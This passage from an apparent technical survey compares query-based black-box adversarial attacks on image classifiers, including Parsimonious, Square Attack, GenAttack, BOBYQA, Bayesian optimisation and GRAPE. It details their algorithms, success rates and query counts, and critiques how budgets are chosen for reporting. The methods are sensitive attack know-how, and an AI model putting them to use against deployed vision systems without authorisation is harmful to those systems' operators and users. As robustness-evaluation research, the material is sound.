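5. Split every block into four, let the small blocks inherit the sign of the large one, and start again.

The second step saves queries by skipping most of the measurements in an ordinary greedy search, which measures every remaining block again after each addition. Skipping them is safe if gains can only shrink as S grows, a property called submodularity, because an old gain is then an upper bound on the current one. Classification losses don't have this property in general. In a two-pixel example from Moon and colleagues, flipping the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is at −ε but by 1.43 if the first is at +ε. Parsimonious can therefore leave a valuable block far down the list. This seems to matter little in practice, since greedy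 insertion reached about the same loss as projected gradient descent on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

The attack starts with blocks of 4×4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32×32 on ImageNet, where it builds its noise at 256×256 and then resizes it. Both sizes give an 8×8 grid in each of three colour channels, or 192 blocks, which the attack handles in groups of 64. Moon and colleagues' untargeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 took a median of 237 queries, so half of them ended during the first pass over these blocks or soon after it.

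The Square Attack also sets values to −ε or +ε but measures no gains. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel. At every iteration it picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to −ε or +ε at random, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Each iteration takes one query. The method closely resembles the (1+1) strategy, but uses squares in place of Gaussian or Cauchy steps. The squares can lie anywhere and overlap, unlike the blocks of Parsimonious, which sit on a grid.

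A schedule fixed in advance sets the size of the squares. The side is the whole number nearest to √(p·w²) for an image w pixels wide, where p is the share of the image to change. With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. If p starts at 5%, the side falls from 50 pixels to 3 on a 224×224 image. For other budgets, Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale the schedule to fit. The attack's success at 1,000 queries therefore depends on whether the attacker planned for 1,000 or 3,000, and a curve of success against queries from one long run can understate how well the attack would do with a smaller budget.

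### Three attacks that can stop inside the box

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, evolved a population of only six perturbed images, each of which starts with uniform random noise between −ε and +ε. The fitness of a candidate is the log-odds of the target class, log p_t − log(1 − p_t). In each generation, the best candidate survives unchanged, and the algorithm fills the other five places as follows:

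1. Selection: draw two parents at random, with higher probabilities for fitter candidates.
2. Crossover: build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other.
3. Mutation: add uniform noise to a small random share of the child's values, then clip the child to the box.

The published crossover rule takes a value from the first parent with probability equal to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitnesses. Taken literally, this favours the weaker parent, because fitness is negative until the target class has a probability above one half. With fitnesses of −10 and −5, the first parent would supply two thirds of the values despite being the weaker one. The released code may handle this differently.

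On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues evolved the noise on a 96×96 grid and stretched it to full image size. They also made mutations rarer and smaller whenever the best fitness stalled. Together, these changes cut the median number of queries for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05 from 97,493 to 11,081. The test used 100 images and a budget of a million queries per image.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, estimated gradients from mirrored pairs of random directions, much as NES does, but took a different kind of step. The attack keeps a running average of its gradient estimates:

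m ← βm + (1 − β)ĝ.

It then finds the corner that this average favours, v = x + ε·sign(m), and moves the current point z part of the way there:

z ← (1 − γ)z + γv.

z is always a weighted average of points in the box, so it stays inside the box and needs clipping only to keep pixels in their valid range. It also tends to stay away from the edges, which Chen and colleagues wanted because one of their aims was a perturbation smaller than the limit. Smaller perturbations don't score higher in a comparison that treats every change up to ε as equally good.

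BOBYQA (bound optimisation by quadratic approximation) is a general-purpose optimiser from 2009. It fits a quadratic surrogate to the loss at a set of queried points, then searches for the surrogate's best point within a trust region (a neighbourhood where the fit should be good). It queries that point, substitutes it for an old one in the set, and refits the quadratic. Many quadratics pass through a small number of points, so BOBYQA uses the one whose second-order terms differ least from those of the previous fit.

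Ughi and colleagues dropped the second-order terms. A linear model of b variables needs only b + 1 points: the current image and one change along each variable. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) had earlier found, in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, that a quadratic model with 2b + 1 starting points reduced the loss no faster per iteration, so its extra queries brought no benefit. They worked on 50 variables at a time, using 51 queries to build the model and about five more to act on it.

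Those five steps usually took the search to a corner of the box, after which it hardly moved. A linear function on a box is always largest at a corner, so BOBYQA in its linear form ends up in much the same places as Parsimonious. But BOBYQA derives the signs for a whole batch from one set of slopes, whereas Parsimonious chooses them one block at a time.

### Fewer variables at a time

Like other model-based methods, BOBYQA can't handle a whole image at once. Ughi and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways, which also cover much of what the rival attacks do.

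Sub-sampling optimises a small batch of variables while the others stay fixed, then moves on to the next batch. An ℓ∞ limit allows this because it restricts each variable separately. The batches can be drawn at random, taken from a random partition that covers every variable once, or ordered to start with the pixels whose neighbourhoods vary most in brightness. In trials with BOBYQA on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, starting with those pixels consistently succeeded more often for the same number of queries, apparently because high-contrast regions influence the classifier more than flat ones.

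Lifting optimises a coarse grid first and refines it later. The perturbation is a sum over levels,

δ = D₁u₁ + D₂u₂ + D₃u₃ + …,

where uₖ holds one value per block at level k and the matrix Dₖ copies each value to all the pixels of its block. BOBYQA starts with 2×2 blocks in three colour channels, which makes 12 variables, and each level has four times as many as the one before. The tiling that Meunier and colleagues used amounts to a single level of this scheme. Without lifting, one pass over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in batches of 50 would take about 3,470 queries, more than the whole budget in this comparison.

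The five attacks differ in their search spaces as well as their optimisers, so a difference in success could come from either. Parsimonious starts with a grid of 192 blocks and refines it, and the Square Attack shrinks its squares as it runs. GenAttack, as Alzantot and colleagues describe it, keeps to one grid of fixed size, while the Frank-Wolfe attack draws its random directions in the full image space.

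### Results with and without adversarial training

All attacks targeted a ResNet50 trained either normally or adversarially. On CIFAR-10, Ughi and colleagues took ten correctly classified images from each of the ten classes and attacked each image towards all nine other classes, giving 900 attacks per setting with a budget of 3,000 queries per attack. On ImageNet, they used random images and random target classes, with 160 to 200 attacks per setting and a budget of 15,000 queries per attack. The table shows success rates for the three strongest attacks.

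| Network and limit | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, ε = 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, ε = 0.005 | 3,000 | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ε = 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, ε = 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

The Square Attack was the best choice against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and Parsimonious was the best against both adversarially trained networks. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the Square Attack beat Parsimonious by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the values of ε. It led at ε = 0.1, but its success rate fell faster as ε decreased. At the small end of the range, Parsimonious did better than the Square Attack, and BOBYQA's final success rate was 1.42 times the Square Attack's.

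Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If the attacks were independent, the difference between two success rates near 25% would have a standard error of about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 points on ImageNet. Parsimonious's 9-point lead over BOBYQA on the adversarially trained ImageNet network would then be just under two standard errors. The Square Attack's deficit on that network and its lead on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network are both far too large to be chance. The real uncertainty could be smaller, since all methods attacked the same images, or larger on CIFAR-10, where the 900 attacks used only 100 different images.

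Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the Square Attack does best on some tasks and the other optimisers on others. In the second row of the table, the Square Attack won clearly on an ordinary network at ε = 0.005, although this network was harder to attack than the adversarially trained one at ε = 0.05, with a best success rate of 20% compared with 29%. Adversarial training must have changed something besides the difficulty, perhaps the sensitivity that the Square Attack exploits. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose thin stripes and single-coloured squares because they had found ordinary networks particularly sensitive to them, and training on perturbed images may reduce that sensitivity. Running the attack on a robust network with several different starting patterns would test part of this explanation.

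The other two attacks did worse. The Frank-Wolfe attack did about as well as the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at very small ε but worse on ImageNet, where the Square Attack succeeded 1.66 times as often at ε = 0.05. This is probably because its gradient estimates are less accurate on ImageNet. With 25 random directions, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is about 0.09 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is as low as for NES without tiling, and the attack has no coarse grid to compensate.

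GenAttack came last in almost every setting. On ImageNet, the budget of 15,000 queries was probably part of the reason, since GenAttack's developers reported a median of 11,081. Its initial noise is also weak. The noise is drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, so the first generation uses on average only half of the change allowed, and a population of six leaves few candidates to select from.

### The same search space for three optimisers

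For the test that limited attacks to 1,000 pixel values, Ughi and colleagues chose the values with the most variation around them. They had in mind defences that filter out some kinds of change, and physical attacks that must look like graffiti. The test is equally useful because it made the three optimisers search the same variables, which they did not do in the main experiment. The Square Attack had to use single-pixel squares, Parsimonious began on its finest grid, and BOBYQA ran without lifting.

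Without lifting, Parsimonious and the Square Attack performed almost identically at large ε. Parsimonious did better at ε = 0.05, and BOBYQA beat both as ε fell further. With lifting, the Square Attack was the best attack on the same network even at ε = 0.005, so its advantage on small images at tight limits seems to come from the squares rather than from its rule for accepting changes. The usual ranking may not hold for an evaluator who can't use large patches, for instance because a filter removes them.

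### When searching the corners stops paying

As ε shrank, the advantage of corner searches over BOBYQA shrank or disappeared on ImageNet and in the 1,000-pixel test, even though the linear argument for corners becomes more accurate at smaller ε. This is probably because the argument concerns where the best perturbation lies, while the query count depends on how quickly a method finds a good enough one.

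At large ε, a sizeable share of the box's corners fool the network, which is why a single query with random tiles so often succeeded in Meunier and colleagues' untargeted attacks. A method that jumps between corners soon finds one that works, and measuring slopes carefully wastes queries. The loss also curves within a large box, so a slope measured near the current point poorly predicts the loss at a distant corner, whereas flipping a block from −ε to +ε measures the effect of that flip directly.

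At small ε, few corners fool the classifier, so the attacker has to get most of the important signs right. If the loss were exactly linear, BOBYQA would learn all 50 slopes of a batch from 51 queries and could then go straight to the best corner. With its five extra steps, it would use about 1.1 queries per variable. Parsimonious would need one query per block for the first gains, then two more for each block it adds, one before adding it and one when looking for removals. If half of the blocks belong in S, this makes about two queries per block. The Square Attack would progressively slow down, because more and more of its random changes would reverse signs that were already right.

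This count ignores the fact that real losses aren't linear and that large blocks reduce the number of signs that matter. Using large blocks helps the Square Attack and Parsimonious as well as BOBYQA. But the count fits the 1,000-pixel test, where there are no large blocks and the model-based attack gains as ε falls.

Corner searches also depend on the norm, because an ℓ2 ball has no corners. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed a separate ℓ2 version of the Square Attack. It picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one and adds the freed amount to the other, so that the total size stays at the limit. Parsimonious can't be adapted to ℓ2 as directly.

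### Published settings and a home entry

Ughi and colleagues tested the optimisers on the same images and networks with the same budgets, which removes much of what makes query counts from separate papers hard to compare. They also ran each competing method from its developers' public code, so a poor reimplementation can't explain why one did worse.

Published settings are not neutral, though, because each attack's developers chose them for their own experiments, mainly on undefended networks and often with larger budgets. GenAttack's came from runs of up to 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and a million on ImageNet. Parsimonious is a partial exception. Moon and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on an adversarially trained network, so its settings for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 test in this comparison came from a similar task. In their untargeted attacks at ε = 8/255, Parsimonious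 succeeded on 48.0% of images within 20,000 queries, compared with 38.6% for bandits and 29.5% for NES.

Parsimonious also has less to tune. Its only setting is the size of the first blocks, and Moon and colleagues found that its success on ImageNet stayed high with blocks of 32, 64 or 128 pixels. They had to retune NES and bandits when they changed ε. An attack that works without tuning has an advantage in any comparison where nobody tunes its rivals, and it is also useful to an evaluator facing an unfamiliar model. But the comparison doesn't show whether the Square Attack would still fail on the adversarially trained ImageNet network if its starting pattern and first square size were adjusted.

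Unlike the other attacks, BOBYQA was designed by the people who ran the comparison. Between their two papers, they changed its first grid from 4×4 to 2×2 blocks per colour channel and extended lifting to CIFAR-10, while the rival attacks kept their published settings. Such unequal tuning can decide a close comparison. BOBYQA still did not perform best in most settings, which makes the results for the other attacks easier to believe. The claim that BOBYQA is the better choice at small ε needs more caution.

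The earlier paper, by Ughi and colleagues, argued more strongly that model-based search is preferable once the task becomes hard. It compared BOBYQA, a model-based method, with GenAttack, Parsimonious and the Square Attack on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and on Inception-v3 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, with 3,000 queries, BOBYQA succeeded 1.15 times as often as the Square Attack. The ratio rose to 1.59 on a network protected by distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of another.

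Ten months later, the Square Attack beat BOBYQA on a ResNet50 at an even smaller ε, and Parsimonious had the advantage under adversarial training. The network, the defence and BOBYQA's settings had all changed, so it is unclear which change reversed the order. The same team ran both comparisons with the same public code for the rival attacks, so the reversal is good evidence that a ranking from one network and one defence may not carry over to another.

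### The Square Attack as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Papers on newer attacks still use the Square Attack as their main baseline. Two recent comparisons test parts of the 2020 ranking on more modern networks. Both used untargeted attacks, and neither included GenAttack, Frank-Wolfe or BOBYQA.

Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, attacked 19 ImageNet networks, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt models. All but one, an ordinary ResNet-50, were robust models from a public benchmark. The tests used 5,000 images, ε = 4/255, and budgets of 100 and 1,000 queries. After 1,000 queries, the results agreed in direction with the older ranking. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the Square Attack succeeded on 84.6% of images and Parsimonious on 72.0%. Parsimonious did better than Square on 16 of the 18 robust networks, tied on one and did worse on one.

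Parsimonious led by only about 0.5 percentage points on average over the robust networks, compared with 26 points in the targeted attacks of 2020. The two figures are not on the same scale, because Oe and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the network gets wrong without an attack, so a network with 77% accuracy would score 23% before the first query. Even so, the Square Attack did not collapse on any of these networks. Its 7% in 2020 may therefore be particular to targeted attacks or to the network and settings of that test, and is weak grounds for leaving the attack out of an evaluation of robust models.

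The ranking also depended on the query budget. After 100 queries, SignHunter, which flips the sign of the perturbation in ever smaller horizontal strips, was the best of the older attacks on all 19 networks. After 1,000 queries, it was behind both Parsimonious and the Square Attack on all 18 robust networks.

The Superpixel Attack is a corner search whose blocks are superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The attack starts with +ε everywhere and flips the sign of one superpixel in one colour channel at a time, in random order, keeping each flip that does not lower the loss. When it has tried them all, it divides the image into about four times as many superpixels and continues. It resembles Parsimonious without the list of gains. After 1,000 queries it had the highest success rate on all 19 networks, by 2.1 points on average over the best older attack. After 100 queries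 it had the highest rate on 18 of them, losing to SignHunter on the ordinary ResNet-50.

Oe and colleagues traced part of this to the shape of the regions. On one robust ResNet-18, they kept the search rule fixed and varied how compact the regions were and how strongly they followed colour. Compact regions of uniform colour gave the highest success rates. The comparison has limitations: that ResNet-18 is also one of the 19 test networks, the competing attacks were run with their original settings, and each attack ran with a single seed. Even so, the average lead of 2.1 points is consistent enough across networks to suggest that the shape of the regions deserves as much attention as the optimiser.

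*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) proposes RIBA, an attack that uses another form of model-based search. RIBA trains a very small neural network on the queries made so far to predict the loss of a perturbation. It uses these predictions to adjust a Gaussian distribution over perturbations, then draws the next query from that distribution. The network and the Gaussian serve the same purposes as BOBYQA's linear fit and trust region. The table compares RIBA with the Square Attack under a budget of 10,000 queries, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The means and medians cover only successful runs, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

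| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | All-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square | 100% | 147 | 67 | 147 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 | 107 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 260 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 317 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square | 99.9% | 204 | 102 | 214 |
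| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 | 311 |

RIBA is better on the small images. On ImageNet, the Square Attack needs fewer queries on average on both networks, but RIBA has the lower median on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Krone and colleagues attribute the transformer result to the Square Attack's striped start, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for convolutional networks. The Square Attack's medians support this explanation: 31 queries on Inception-v3 and 102 on the transformer, although its means were similar.

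On Inception-v3, the Square Attack used fewer queries overall, but RIBA used fewer on difficult images. On the hardest 5%, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and the Square Attack 2,779. The overall means imply that the other 95% took about 143 queries with RIBA and 86 with the Square Attack. A learned model saves queries only when an attack lasts long enough to use it, much as BOBYQA became competitive only at tight limits. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on the CIFAR-10 network in the table and ran the Square Attack with its suggested settings, so the ImageNet rows are the fairer test.

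They also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same rate as projected gradient descent. They did not run the Square Attack on that network.

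## Bayesian optimisation with a few hundred queries, and the choice of budgets to report

Bayesian optimisation is also a model-based search, but its model gives both a prediction and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the attack uses both to choose the next query. Engineers use it when each evaluation is expensive, as with a physical experiment, and they can run only a few hundred. As an attack, it also does best at small budgets. On ImageNet networks it did better than the attacks it was compared with up to about 200 queries, but two of them did better above about 1,000, so which attack looks best depends on the budget chosen.

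### How the attack chooses a query

The model is a Gaussian process. It treats the losses at any set of perturbations as jointly Gaussian, with a stronger correlation between two losses the closer their perturbations are. A function called the kernel sets how fast the correlation falls with distance. The attacks below all use a Matérn kernel, usually this one:

k(u, u′) = θ² · (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5·r).

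Here r is the distance between the perturbations u and u′ after dividing each coordinate by a length scale. The losses at u and u′ have a correlation of 0.52 when r = 1 and 0.03 when r = 3.

Suppose the attacker has made t queries and put the losses, shifted to average zero, in a vector y. The prediction for an untried perturbation u is then a Gaussian with mean and variance

μ(u) = k(u)ᵀ K⁻¹ y and σ²(u) = k(u, u) − k(u)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(u).

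K is the t×t matrix of kernel values between past queries, and k(u) is the vector of kernel values between u and each past query. The variance is zero at points already queried and grows with distance from them.

An acquisition rule turns the mean and variance into a score for each possible query. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the loss at u would exceed the best loss so far, b, counting a shortfall as zero:

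EI(u) = (μ − b)·Φ(s) + σ·φ(s), with s = (μ − b)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Say the best loss so far is −1. A candidate with a predicted loss of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.11. One with a predicted loss of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.20, so the attacker tries the second, although its predicted loss is worse. Another common rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a fixed multiple of σ to μ.

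The whole attack goes as follows:

1. Query a few random perturbations.
2. Fit the length scales and other constants of the kernel to the losses so far.
3. Find the perturbation with the highest acquisition score. This takes computing time but no queries.
4. Scale that perturbation up to the size of the image, clip it to the allowed box and query it.
5. Stop if the classifier gets it wrong. Otherwise return to step 2.

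The scaling in step 4 is necessary because Bayesian optimisation usually handles about 20 variables or fewer (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020, *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*). Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*) used tiling, with grids of 48 to 972 values. In their tests on handwritten digits, smaller grids gave higher success rates than the full 784 pixels, though a grid of nine values was too coarse.

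### Why each query takes longer to choose

Computing the mean and variance requires solving linear equations in K, which takes about t³/3 operations by the standard method. Going from 200 queries to 10,000 multiplies this work by 125,000 and the memory for K by 2,500, to 800 megabytes. Adding a single query to an existing solution takes about t² operations, but new length scales change almost every entry of K, so each refit starts from scratch. Ru and colleagues refitted only once every five queries to save time.

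NES and the Square Attack, by contrast, do the same amount of computing for the ten-thousandth query as for the first. Ru and colleagues therefore recommend their method only where the money, time or risk of detection involved in a query matters much more than the computation.

### Two hundred queries on ImageNet

Shukla and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05, using 10,000 correctly classified images. They started from five random perturbations and used expected improvement. They compared their method with NES, Parsimonious and the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues, all with their developers' settings.

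The bandit attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient on a coarse grid. At each step it forms two directions, one by adding a random change to the estimate and the other by subtracting the same change. It makes one query in each direction, shifts the estimate towards the one with the higher loss, and moves the image along the new estimate. Each update takes two queries, so a budget of 200 allows about 100 updates. NES used batches of 100 queries, so the same budget allowed only two.

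The table gives the results at a budget of 200 queries. The means and medians cover successes only. The last column is calculated from the other figures and counts each failure as 200 queries.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | All-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Bayesian | 74.2% | 17 | 6 | 64 |
| ResNet50 | Parsimonious | 72.3% | 79 | 73 | 113 |
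| ResNet50 | Bandits | 56.6% | 44 | 20 | 112 |
| ResNet50 | NES | 15.2% | 152 | 200 | 193 |
| Inception-v3 | Bayesian | 81.6% | 13 | 6 | 47 |
| Inception-v3 | Parsimonious | 70.8% | 80 | 73 | 115 |
| Inception-v3 | Bandits | 66.4% | 40 | 16 | 94 |
| VGG16 | Bayesian | 63.0% | 22 | 6 | 88 |
| VGG16 | Parsimonious | 60.2% | 84 | 74 | 130 |
| VGG16 | Bandits | 62.1% | 45 | 20 | 104 |

Shukla and colleagues report 80% fewer queries on average than the next best method, Parsimonious, but that average excludes failed attacks. Over all runs, the reduction relative to Parsimonious is 43% on ResNet50, 59% on Inception-v3 and 32% on VGG16. Relative to bandits on VGG16, it is only 15%, and the two methods' success rates differ by less than one percentage point, which could be chance.

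The Bayesian attack made most of its progress very early. On ResNet50 it averaged 17 queries, so at least 88% of its successes must have come within the first 100. Its success rate had therefore nearly levelled off by 200 queries, while those of the other attacks were still rising. Parsimonious, for instance, starts with 192 blocks on ImageNet, so by then it had barely had enough queries to measure each one. Above 1,000 queries, both Parsimonious and bandits had higher success rates than the Bayesian attack. One reason may be that the Bayesian attack, as run here, used a fixed coarse grid, whereas Parsimonious can split its blocks.

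### How much the model contributes

The attack starts with five random queries and, in the published procedure, checks for success only after the first query chosen by the model. The median of 6 is therefore the lowest count it can record, and at least half of the successes on every network were recorded at that count. Shukla and colleagues, like Qiu and colleagues, started from clipped normal noise, which often fools ImageNet networks by itself.

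A later label-only version of the attack accidentally tests how much the Gaussian process contributes. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) sets the loss to 0 for a misclassified image and −1 otherwise. The attack stops at the first 0, so every loss used to choose a query is −1. The Gaussian process therefore predicts the same loss everywhere, and only its uncertainty varies, which leads the attack to try perturbations far from those it has already tried. In effect, the attack tries well-spread noise with no feedback about which changes help.

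With 1,000 queries and the same ε, this attack succeeded on 67.5% of images on ResNet50, 78.5% on VGG16 and 44.3% on Inception-v3. Its mean of 34 queries on VGG16 implies a success rate of at least 65% by query 200, no worse than the earlier attack's 63.0% with access to the scores. On Inception-v3 the scores helped a great deal, since the earlier attack reached 81.6% with only 200 queries. The label-only test used 1,000 images, so its rates are uncertain by about 1.5 points. Still, part of the early lead on ImageNet clearly comes from the noise, and neither paper compares the attack with random corners at the same budget.

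### Harder attacks and a stronger rival

Random noise rarely produces a chosen target class, so Ru and colleagues' targeted attacks are a better test of the model. They limited each attack to 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, just above GenAttack's reported median, and 2,000 on ImageNet. Both tests used ε = 0.05.

Two variants improve on the basic method. The first chooses the size of the search grid during the attack. It fits a Gaussian process to the past queries on each candidate grid and keeps the grid that makes the observed losses most probable, which needs no extra queries. The second splits the variables into groups, which it learns from the data, and models the loss as a sum of one function per group, so each function depends on fewer variables.

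| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, grouped variables | 87% | 60% |
| Bayesian, learned grid size | 87% | 32% |
| Bayesian, basic | 72% | 16% |
| GenAttack | 68% | 12% |

The basic version barely beat GenAttack, so most of the advantage came from the better models. The ImageNet test used only 50 images, but 30 successes against 6 is too large a gap to be chance. GenAttack caught up when given more queries, reaching a 60% success rate on ImageNet after 4,711. It was also a weak baseline, coming last in almost every setting Ughi and colleagues compared.

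*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) includes the Square Attack and reports untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with a reduced search space on ImageNet and the full image on CIFAR-10. Means and medians again cover only successful attacks.

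| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Bayesian | 94.1% | 104 | 58 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square | 76.8% | 194 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Bayesian | 86.7% | 170 | 116 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square | 71.0% | 188 | 74 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | Bayesian | 98.2% | 102 | 61 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | Square | 97.8% | 95 | 17 |
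| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Bayesian | 99.6% | 83 | 44 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Square | 94.2% | 206 | 100 |

Bayesian optimisation has the higher success rate in every row, and on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks it reached 20% to 26%, against 12% to 15% for the Square Attack. But on MobileNet-v2 the Square Attack had succeeded on about half of all images by query 17, while Bayesian optimisation took until around query 61 to do the same. Bayesian optimisation is therefore not always better at very small budgets. The Square Attack starts with stripes, which are a good first guess on many convolutional networks, while Cheng and colleagues spent their first ten queries on random points.

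Their own method also uses a second network, which the attacker holds, and models only the difference between the two networks' losses. This cut the mean number of queries on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 to 15. On ImageNet the two networks were less alike, and giving the second network's loss full weight lowered the success rate on Inception-v3 to 85.4%. Learning the weight from the queries raised the success rate to 94.4%, barely above that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

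### GRAPE and the question of baselines

Some newer Bayesian methods search near the current point instead of over the whole box. They model the loss with a Gaussian process, which also gives a Gaussian distribution for its gradient. The attacker can therefore compute the mean μᵥ and standard deviation σᵥ of the slope along any direction v without measuring a gradient. One of these methods, MPD, moves in the direction most likely to improve the loss. A later paper, *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026), argues that this favours directions where improvement is likely but the loss is nearly flat.

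Their attack, published in August 2026, minimises the margin between the right class and the best wrong one, so a negative slope is an improvement. Suppose the slope has mean −2 and standard deviation 1 along one direction, and mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 along another. Both have a 97.7% chance of being negative, but the expected decrease, given that the slope is negative, is 2.05 for the first and 0.21 for the second. GRAPE chooses the direction that maximises this conditional decrease,

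P(v) = σᵥ · [ φ(γ)/Φ(−γ) − γ ], with γ = μᵥ/σᵥ.

The attack alternates between two stages. It first makes five queries near the current point, chosen because they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the gradient the most. It then takes up to 30 steps, choosing a new direction after each one. Because P(v) ignores cases where the loss gets worse, it also gives uncertain directions higher scores. A direction with mean slope 0 and standard deviation 3 scores 2.39 and would be chosen over both directions above, although it is as likely to worsen the loss as to improve it. The five preliminary queries reduce this risk.

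Suwandi and Yin attacked classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 and a budget of 2,000 queries, and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.2 and a budget of 4,000. They compared GRAPE with random search and seven Bayesian methods, six of which are in the table. The table gives the mean number of queries over ten runs, counting each failed run as using the full budget.

| Method | How it searches | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
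|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | Largest expected decrease | 216 | 341 |
| NeST-BO | Newton steps from modelled gradient and curvature | 719 | 1,123 |
| MPD | Most probable descent | 827 | 1,338 |
| MinUCB | Lowest confidence bound nearby | 891 | 1,449 |
| GIBO | Mean gradient | 981 | 1,613 |
| TuRBO | Several trust regions | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | Expected improvement over the whole box | 1,589 | 2,563 |
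| Random search | Uniform noise | 1,971 | 3,222 |

GRAPE needed less than a third of the queries of its nearest rival. The direction rule mattered most, since GRAPE still needed only 371 queries on MNIST with random points in place of the five chosen queries. Step size explains some of the gap to MPD, which took steps a tenth as long as GRAPE's. With steps that short, GRAPE needed 392 queries. The reported standard deviation of 498 for random search on MNIST must be wrong or come from a different budget, because ten values capped at 2,000 with a mean of 1,971 can't have a standard deviation above about 250.

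The GRAPE comparison omits Square Attack, Parsimonious and NES, and results from elsewhere suggest that this matters. Krone and colleagues' Square Attack averaged 147 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, with no failures. GRAPE averaged 341 on the same type of network with a perturbation limit more than six times as loose. Its baselines also look weak. Standard Bayesian optimisation took 2,563 queries in the GRAPE comparison, while Cheng and colleagues' version averaged about 87 over all runs on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, again at 8/255. The networks, acquisition rules and search spaces differ, and it is unclear which of these differences causes the thirtyfold gap. GRAPE may well be the best of the local Bayesian methods, but there is no evidence yet that it beats a random search over squares, which takes little computation.

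GRAPE's computing time also matters when queries are fast. It took 94 seconds per attack on MNIST, while random search took 51 seconds despite using nine times as many queries.

### Budget grids when the curves cross

A budget grid is the set of budgets at which a comparison reports or averages success rates. If one attack leads at every budget, any grid gives the same winner. If the curves cross, as they did for Shukla and colleagues, the grid can decide. The following constructed example has two methods:

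| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 65% | 58.3% |
| B | 10% | 65% | 95% | 56.7% |

A has the higher average although B leads at two of the three budgets. On an evenly spaced grid of 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 queries, B has the higher average. Success rates can't fall as the budget grows, so B has at least 65% at every point and A has at most 65%. B's average is at least 7.5 points higher.

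Averaging the success rate over a fine, even grid of budgets ranks attacks by their mean number of queries over all runs, because that mean is the area above the success curve. On a fine logarithmic grid, whose points rise by a constant factor, the average ranks attacks by the geometric mean, with failures again counted as Q and successes below the lowest budget counted as that budget. Cutting a run from 200 queries to 100 then raises the average success rate as much as cutting one from 10,000 to 5,000. On the even grid, the second cut raises it fifty times as much as the first.

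A logarithmic grid makes sense when proportional savings matter, or when the budget is as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 queries as between 1,000 and 10,000. An evenly spaced grid suits an evaluator who pays a fixed price per query and cares about the total bill. If a rate limit fixes the budget, only the success rate at that budget matters. For untargeted attacks, the low end of a logarithmic grid also needs a random-noise baseline.

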